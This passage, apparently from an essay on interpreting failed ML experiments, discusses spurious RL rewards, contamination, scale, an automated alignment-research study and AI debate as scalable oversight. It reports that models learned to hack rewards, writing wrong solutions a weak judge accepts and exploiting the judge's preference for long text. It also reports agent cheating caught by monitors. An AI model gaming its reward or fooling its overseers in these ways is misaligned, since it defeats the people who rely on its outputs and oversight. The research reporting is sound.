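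OLMo2-7B-SFT is the clearest case of a failure due to the base model. It used Python in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of the others. The format and wrong-answer rewards alone lowered its score, but they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points when Shao and colleagues also required answers to contain no Python. The original failures therefore depended on this model's overuse of Python.

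It is still strange that random rewards have any consistent effect. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, and with coin-flip rewards these differences average zero. Shao and colleagues suspected a safeguard called clipping, which stops rewarding a rise in the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once the rise exceeds a set proportion, here 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. One that starts at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Random updates could therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. In their experiments, the gain was no longer reliable without clipping. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping the main explanation and treats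 the code habit as one example of what clipping can amplify.

### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for the explanation in the model's training data rather than its habits. They suspected contamination, meaning that the training data included test problems. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. This contrast is hard to explain unless many of the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

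If Qwen had seen the answers during training, random rewards may have helped it recall them. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME competition exams fit this explanation. Random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Chance could explain some of the difference, since scores on such short exams vary widely between runs.

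Wu and colleagues also built RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which Qwen could not have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on both five-step and ten-step problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength at maths, had caused the gains on MATH-500.

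The audit is strong evidence of contamination, but the training experiment is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains. RandomCalculation is new, but it also differs from MATH-500 in testing long arithmetic, and exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close ones. If random rewards help only a model that already solves most of the problems, they would fail on this test even if the two benchmarks were equally contaminated. New competition problems as easy for Qwen as those in MATH-500 would better distinguish the two explanations.

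*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later looked for memorisation inside the model and attributed the gains to particular layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so the analysis may show how recall works but cannot independently confirm that those questions had leaked.

### Other explanations for the same scores

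Researchers have also blamed the algorithm, the starting score and the match between model and task. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning algorithms leave performance flat under random rewards, as one would expect, while PPO and GRPO can raise or lower it considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured the untrained model badly and so reported too low a starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without any training, which gives their objection some support. *Mirage or Method?* instead emphasizes the match between model and task, meaning whether the untrained model can already solve the task within several attempts.

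Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rejected both clipping and contamination as sufficient explanations. They trained the same Qwen model as Shao's team with random rewards and got nearly the opposite result, with scores often rising without clipping and sometimes falling with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the training signal was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. Clipping could still matter, because small pushes in the same direction can add up over hundreds of updates while larger random ones cancel out. Chance may also explain part of the conflict, since Shao and colleagues had found that runs without clipping vary widely between seeds.

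Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards are more likely to help a strong model. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. Before rescaling, correct rewards would give those answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G over the group average. Random rewards give them zero on average, so this advantage is lost. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are. The formula explains why random rewards do less damage to a strong model, but not why the model improves, since an average advantage of zero does not steer training towards correct answers.

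Chen and colleagues reported two results as evidence against contamination. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's outputs improved, and the small Qwen maths model, which may itself be contaminated, improved much less. The weaker Qwen gains suggest that contamination alone is not enough to produce large gains. The Llama gains do not show that contamination is unnecessary, because both the original Llama model and its teacher were contaminated on MATH-500. Contamination therefore probably still explains part of Qwen's gains on this benchmark, but how much is unknown.

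Researchers can test a new kind of reward before this dispute is settled. Shao and colleagues recommend testing on models with different pretraining data and including a random reward as a baseline. If the new reward beats the random one on several model families, its information probably helps. If it works only on Qwen and does no better there than the random reward, its success is not evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. If it fails only on Llama, researchers should check what Llama could already do before blaming the reward.

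### Results that changed with model size

A change in model size can have the same effect as a change of model family. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that preference training lowered small models' scores on a wide range of language tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. A laboratory with only small models could have run the experiment perfectly and still concluded that preference training reduces ability in general, which is wrong for large models.

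Even a trend across several model sizes can mislead, because it may reverse in larger models. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) tested these tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. Performance fell and then recovered in the largest models on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose on one. One of the tasks asks whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, in cases where the outcome suggests the wrong answer. Larger models had increasingly judged by the outcome, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 reversed this trend.

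### Methods found by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides more recent evidence on scale. In this study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train bad behaviour out of models. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

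On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 50%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An automatic check also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability. The table shows how many methods the agents proposed for each failure, the best valid result, and the larger model used to test whether a leading method transferred.

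| Alignment failure | Methods proposed | Best share of gap closed | Small → larger model (size ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Qwen → Qwen (2×) |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | Gemma → Gemma (4.5×) |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | Qwen → Qwen (2×) |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | Phi → OLMo (1.8×) |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | OLMo → Phi (2×) |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Phi → Phi (3.7×) |
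| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Llama → Phi (4.7×) |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Llama → Llama (2.7×) |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | OLMo → Phi (2×) |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | Qwen → Qwen (2×) |

These counts add up to 1,660 methods. The best score improved across attempts on all ten failures, so a poor result from an early method did not show that training could not reduce the behaviour. The final scores are somewhat too high, because picking the best of about 150 noisy results favours lucky ones. However, the top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also used monitors, which detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent records, and excluded those cases.

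The search also shows that one attempt at an idea is weak evidence about whether it works. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. For three of them, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of repeated attempts to beat the human ideas. Some of the human ideas might have worked after the same amount of revision.

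To test scale, the team trained the larger model with one leading method per failure. Performance on the unseen benchmark still improved in all ten cases. Four of these tests, including the one with the largest size ratio, also changed the model family. That makes their success more impressive, but if one had failed, the test would not have shown whether size or family was responsible. The largest step within one family was from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B.

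Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran new searches on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. This supports automated search at larger scale, but it does not show that methods found on small models would transfer to models of this size, because the agents searched on the large models directly. In another early test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on these failures.

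### When a trend supports a prediction about scale

"It will work at larger scale" is a reasonable defence of a failed method if its effect has already improved across several model sizes. The models should come from one family, and each needs adequate tuning. Suppose a method changes accuracy by −4, −2 and 0 points on models with one, four and 16 billion parameters. A straight line fitted to these results against the logarithm of model size predicts a gain of 2 points at 64 billion. If each result has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the predicted effect runs from −4 to 8, so the data are compatible with a clear loss. With standard errors of half a point, the interval is 0.5 to 3.5, so the prediction deserves some confidence. Both intervals assume that the trend stays linear, but the inverse-scaling tasks show that it may not.

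Without such measurements, the defence is speculative. Testing at two sizes, as in the automated researchers study, can show that an effect survived one increase in size but not how it will change over the next ten. A flat or worsening trend counts against the defence unless there is a specific reason to expect a reversal. As with any other setting, the defender should name the size at which the method should start working. A later section considers agendas whose defenders keep raising that size.

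The opposite mistake is to assume that a method that works at small scale will also work at larger scale. A larger model may already do what the method is meant to teach it, so there is little to gain. It may also have abilities that defeat the method, as when a stronger debater argues more convincingly for a false answer. More training can also undo an early success. When Chen and colleagues trained their Llama model on random rewards without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became so large that performance collapsed. A team with only enough computing power for the first 100 steps would have reported the 11-point gain without seeing the collapse.

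## Failures caused by the task, the comparison or the measure

A method can have correct code, good settings and a suitable model and still fail because of how researchers tested it. The task may leave the method nothing to add, the baseline may already contain its main benefit, or the score may not measure the improvement. Research on AI debate has had all of these problems. The first experiments found no benefit, later ones found large gains, and the newest found gains for some judges and tasks but not for others.

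### The core idea

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two equally capable debaters try to convince a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and developers reward the one who succeeds. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, explain that this should reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an equally able opponent may expose a false claim. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, treat this condition as debate's specific point of failure. If people are as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths, there is no reason to expect debate to work.

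Most experiments have left out the training that the proposal is about. Researchers ask people or existing models to argue, then measure whether the judge picks the right answer more often.

### Short debates about stories

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between two answers. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments.

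Parrish and colleagues found that, across three ways of choosing the wrong answer, judges' accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, but judges with both still did 1 to 5 points better than judges with only the story. A team that had left out the quotation-only condition might have reported a small success for debate.

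Parrish and colleagues suggested that one reason for the failure was that the two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out the faults in the other's argument. The team tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by adding a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges, who had all done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that rebuttal helped.

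### Hidden stories and stronger debaters

Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY questions but changed most of the rest of the setup. Their debaters were mostly members of New York University's debate team. The judge could not see the story and read only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

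The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 in their place, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate brought no gain over consultancy.

There is good reason to blame that second result on GPT-4 rather than on debate. In GPT-4's debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, and judges rated it much worse than people at answering an opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. A consultant that is bad at deceiving judges makes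 consultancy look safer than it would be with a skilled one, and so reduces debate's apparent advantage.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried stronger model debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade. Debates lasted three rounds, and the story was again hidden from the judge. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

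Human judges were about as accurate with consultancy as in the GPT-4 experiment, and ten points more accurate with debate, as one would expect if GPT-4 had simply argued badly. Comparisons within Khan and colleagues' study provide better evidence. A model judge became more accurate as they made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as they made the consultants more persuasive.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

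Hiding a story is an artificial way to make the judge weaker. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and only three of them hid an article from the judge. The other six included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

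When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. Giving the judge the article worked even better. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate again beat consultancy. Compared with no help, it raised GPT-3.5's scores slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the scores of both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

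*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for a rule that predicts when debate will help. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and nothing was hidden from the judge. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

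In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. A team could measure both before running a debate, instead of assuming that the models are suitable. But there were only five pairings, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models, so general ability might explain the difference. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since a simpler prompt cut the gain in one pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

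The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used human judges again. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and judges chose an answer before and after each debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

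The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be a return towards 50%. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, a final gap of nine points or more would appear about one time in four even if the two methods were equally good.

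Model judges in the same study began with much higher scores. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models barely changed. A judge that is already right 85% of the time has few errors left to correct and many right answers that a misleading argument could overturn.

The judge's ability may also determine which discussion format works best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement collaboratively. For one pair of models, the collaborative format beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. A comparison with only one judge could therefore have favoured either format, depending on the judge.

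### Debate as a way of training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method, its original purpose. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

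The baseline model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model trained with debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain understates the practical benefit, because the baseline's accuracy fell after its peak, and developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. But the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, so slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

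The result also depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. A team that had stopped there would have reported that debate training fails. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the critic from winning this way, but also kept it from explaining complicated errors. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, training raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that those experiments used easier problems and restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens.

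### Which changed assumption explains the change in results?

The table compares the experiments that measured the judge's performance. The last column gives the judge's score with debate minus the score under the comparison condition, in percentage points unless stated otherwise.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Was the source hidden? | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
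| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | People | No, 90 seconds' access | Quotations only | −2 to −5 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | No, five minutes' access | Quotations only | −3 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Yes | Consultancy | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Yes | Consultancy | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Yes | Consultancy; no help | +10; +28 |
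| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | Yes | Consultancy; no help | +22; +28 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four models | On three of nine tasks | Consultancy; no help | Better; mixed |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five models | Five weaker models | No | Proposer without critic | +7 to +16 in three pairings, about 0 in two (macro-F1, explained below) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | No source text | Judge's earlier answer | +16 |
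| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Five commercial models | No source text | Judge's earlier answer | −6 to +6 |

The sharpest contrast is between the null results of Parrish and colleagues and the ten-point gain that Michael and colleagues found a year later with human debaters on the same dataset. Michael and colleagues suggested three explanations: their debaters always had to expect another round of criticism, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story.

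Later evidence counts against the first two. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss from removing rebuttals. But almost all of this evidence comes from debates between models, and skilled human debaters may make better use of a long exchange.

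There is more evidence that hiding the story matters. In the 2024 experiments, the clearest gains over an unaided judge came on tasks where the article was hidden. Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story and had the important quotations in front of them, so the arguments may have had little to add. If so, much of the benefit on reading tasks comes from giving the judge missing evidence, rather than from helping the judge reason about evidence already in view.

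But the comparison changed along with the task. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations alone. This was a demanding baseline because the debate had produced the quotations. Michael and colleagues had no such condition, so their gain may have come from the arguments or from letting a second expert choose quotations. A larger amount of quotation cannot explain the gain, since consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%. However, the consultants' selection was one-sided, and a judge who saw quotations from both sides without the arguments might have done as well as one who saw the debate.

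Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. When they counted only cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, the consultant was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, and judges were more accurate with a consultant than with debate. The choice of baseline matters as much in interpretability, where sparse autoencoders failed to beat linear probes.

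The sequence therefore does not show how much of the change came from the hidden text, the debaters, the judges or the baseline. A cleaner experiment would keep the stories, arguments and judges the same and vary only whether the judges can read the story. It would also include a condition in which judges see quotations from both sides but no arguments. Even this experiment would not show whether debate can help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning, which is the harder problem in supervising a system more capable than people.

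### What the early failures did refute

The null results still count strongly against the claim that one or two short written arguments on each side help people who can already search a text and see the relevant quotations. They also count against the expectation that people judge better whenever they hear both sides. The second study tested one explanation for the first failure, that debate needs rebuttal, and found no support for it with one round of counter-arguments. A designer who wants to help people check documents they can read themselves should take these results seriously, regardless of the later results with hidden stories.

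These results are much weaker evidence on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Parrish and colleagues wrote in the first paper that their study was not strong evidence against debate being broadly useful. Khan and colleagues came closer to testing the core idea by holding a tournament between 20 versions of model debaters. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the truth, but it did not clearly grow with skill outside the tasks with a hidden article.

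Both results may make debate look better than it is, because developers had trained these models to be honest and the models may be bad at lying, as GPT-4 was. Carro and colleagues found a less favorable result when they gave copies of one model different beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels of three. A lone judge with the right answer gave way to the majority 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. In panels of different models, lone judges with the wrong answer gave way more often. This is only indirect evidence about debate, since the judges were discussing one rather than taking part in it, but it shows that being right isn't always an advantage in an exchange of arguments.

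### Scores that reward agreement or penalise caution

Even with a good task and baseline, the wrong method can score higher. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 answers, of which 880 are right. One judge accepts them all and scores 88% while detecting no errors. A second judge accepts 792 of the right answers and rejects 60 of the 120 wrong ones. It scores only 85.2%, but is far more useful for supervision.

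Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by using macro-F1. For each type of answer, right or wrong, the F1 score is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of answers of that type that the judge labels correctly, FP is the number the judge wrongly assigns to that type, and FN is the number of that type the judge misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.94 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.47. The second judge gets 0.91 and 0.45, an average of 0.68, so the ranking reverses. In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points. A team that looked only at overall accuracy might have missed some of this benefit.

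Whether a method appears to fail can also depend on how "I don't know" answers are counted. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues changed the rewards partway through to encourage judges to abstain when unsure. Among judges who saw all the arguments, the share of correct answers fell from 72.2% to 64.7%, but the share of wrong answers also fell, from 20.7% to 13.3%, so accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 78% to 83%. Before the change, judges who saw no arguments were about three points more accurate on the questions they answered than judges who saw them. Under the new rewards, the two groups were level.

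### How an all-or-nothing score can hide progress

Some scores give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent. An exact-match score counts an answer only if every step is right, so its expected value is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Exact-match score on ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
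| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the exact-match score from about 0.11 to 0.35, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 hardly changes the score. On a test of 100 such problems, a model with an accuracy of 0.6 per step would still have a better than even chance of solving none. A team using this test could easily conclude that the method behind the improvement had done nothing.

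Between 2022 and 2024, researchers disputed reports that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were nearly absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often resulted from how answers were scored. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models with a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Tests with more questions also showed that the smaller models had some ability.

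Later replies limited this conclusion. Jason Wei, who had helped to document the sudden jumps, answered that for many tasks people want an exact answer, and a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in pretraining instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until this prediction error fell below a threshold, even under smooth measures. So although all-or-nothing scores can create an apparent jump, they do not account for every one.

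When a method seems to have failed, the right score depends on the claim being tested. Accuracy per step is better for testing whether the method improves reasoning at all, while exact match is better for testing whether people can rely on the final answer.

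## How far failures should lower confidence in the core idea

In the hypothetical debate experiment, the team predicted that the judge would score about five points higher with debate than with a single adviser, but the judge scored one point lower. How much this result should lower the team's confidence in debate depends largely on how sure they were of their auxiliary assumptions, and probability theory can express that dependence exactly.

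### Four cases and one formula

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after someone learns a result. Let H again stand for the core idea, and F for the observed failure. Then

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F).

P(H) is the prior, the probability a person gives the core idea before learning of the failure. P(H | F) is the posterior, the probability they give it afterwards. P(F | H) is the likelihood, the probability of this failure if the core idea is true. P(F) is the probability of the failure averaged over the cases where the idea is true and where it is false.

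The likelihood is hard to judge because a true idea can fail when an auxiliary assumption is false. Let A be the claim that all the auxiliary assumptions are true. Suppose the team gives H a prior of 0.5 and A a prior of 0.7, and regards them as independent. The table gives the probability of each combination before the experiment and after a failure that shows only that H and A are not both true.

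| Core idea | Auxiliary assumptions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | All true | 0.35 | 0 |
| True | At least one false | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| False | All true | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| False | At least one false | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The failure rules out the first row, and the other three stay in the same proportions to one another. Confidence in the core idea drops from 0.5 to 0.23, and in the auxiliaries from 0.7 to 0.54.

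The general formula follows from the same steps. The core idea survives only in the second row, which had a prior of P(H)(1 − P(A|H)). The three surviving rows had a total prior of 1 − P(H)P(A|H). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the result that Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, used to divide the blame:

P(H | not both) = P(H)(1 − P(A|H)) / (1 − P(H)P(A|H)).

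With a prior of 0.5 for the core idea and auxiliary assumptions that are independent of it, a team that was 90% sure of those assumptions should lower its confidence in the core idea to 0.09 after a failure. A team that was only 30% sure of them should lower it to 0.41.

Being 90% sure of each auxiliary is much weaker than being 90% sure that all of them are true. Five independent auxiliaries at 90% each are all true with a probability of 0.59, so a failure leaves the core idea with a probability of 0.29. At 90% each, the eight auxiliaries the debate team listed are all true with a probability of only 0.43, and a failure leaves the core idea at 0.36. The team would have to be about 98.5% sure of each one for a failure to lower the core idea's probability to 0.1.

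The formula uses P(A|H), the probability that the auxiliaries are true if the core idea is true, because the two may not be independent. Suppose the team chose its judge after a small pilot in which debate seemed to help. The pilot may have been a fluke, but if debate does work, it probably works with this judge. P(A|H) is then higher than P(A), so a later failure should lower confidence in the core idea more than a calculation that assumes independence implies.

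Strevens concluded that scientists should test a hypothesis with the most probable auxiliary assumptions available, because otherwise a failure mostly discredits the auxiliaries. For a debate researcher, this favours using a judge and a set of questions with a known record over new ones built for the experiment, even if the new ones suit the theory better.

### Dorling's example from astronomy

The formula assumes that the failure was equally probable in each of the three surviving cases. If it was far more probable in one, nearly all the blame may fall on a single claim. Jon Dorling published the standard example in 1979, and *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997) gives the full calculation.

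Astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate a slow, long-term acceleration in the Moon's motion, but the observed value disagreed with their prediction. H is the part of Newton's theory they used, and A is the assumption that tidal friction is too weak to affect the acceleration noticeably. Dorling gave H a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. He also assumed the observed value was 50 times as probable if tidal friction mattered as it was if it did not matter and Newton was wrong. In the table, ε is the smaller of these probabilities.

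| Newton's theory | Tides negligible | Prior | Probability of the observed value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 50ε | 18ε |
| False | True | 0.06 | ε | 0.06ε |
| False | False | 0.04 | 50ε | 2ε |

The products add up to 20.06ε. The rows where Newton's theory is true add up to 18ε, so its posterior is 18/20.06, or 0.897, barely below the prior of 0.9. The assumption about tides falls from 0.6 to 0.06/20.06, or 0.003. Nobody has to estimate ε, because it cancels out.

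With the same priors, Strevens's formula would give posterior probabilities of 0.78 for Newton's theory and 0.13 for the assumption about tides. The high prior for Newton's theory therefore accounts for only part of the asymmetry. The rest comes from the factor of 50, which reflects Dorling's judgement that no plausible rival theory would have led astronomers to expect the observed value.

Before PPO failed on programming problems, laboratories had already trained successful models with it, so the idea of training against a reward had a high prior probability. Plain PPO then left a model far worse than it started. A faulty implementation explains that result much better than a merely useless idea does, so most of the blame belonged with the implementation. By contrast, when a new idea fails in code with a long record of reproducing published results, the idea should take most of the blame.

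### Whether a result says more than "not both"

Strevens argued that solutions like Dorling's beg the question against anyone who thinks Duhem's problem has no solution. Dorling's factor of 50, for example, does not follow from the failed prediction. Strevens wanted to isolate the change in confidence that comes only from learning that H and A are not both true. As Dietrich and Honenberger explain, Strevens's formula therefore applies only when the result does not significantly affect confidence in either claim in any other way.

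Fitelson and Waterman objected in 2005 that under this condition the actual result doesn't affect the answer, because the priors alone determine it. In their lottery counterexample, H is the claim that the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 5 or 11, and A is the claim that it is numbered 4 to 9. Someone then learns that the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This rules out tickets 4 and 5, the only ones that would make both claims true.

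Suppose there are 12 tickets, so that each claim has a prior of 0.5. Strevens's formula gives a posterior of 0.4 for both. But seven tickets remain, and three fit H while four fit A, so the correct posteriors are 0.43 for H and 0.57 for A. The result raises confidence in A, even though it refutes the combination of A and H.

Strevens does not deny that such cases exist, and he accepted that his formula would not cover every situation. Dietrich and Honenberger still prefer the broader approach, which lets scientists use whatever else they know. Their approach seems right for machine learning. The formula is a sensible default when a reader knows only that a method "did not help", but a reader who has the scores, training curves and transcripts can do better by asking how probable those details are in each of the four cases.

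The debate result needs this fuller treatment because it does not even establish that H and A are not both true. With 400 questions on each side, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the true gain is five points, an observed difference of −1 is 0.22 times as probable as it would be with no gain. Assume that the gain is five points when H and A are both true and zero otherwise, and give all eight auxiliaries together their probability of 0.43. The failure is then

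0.43 × 0.22 + 0.57 ≈ 0.66

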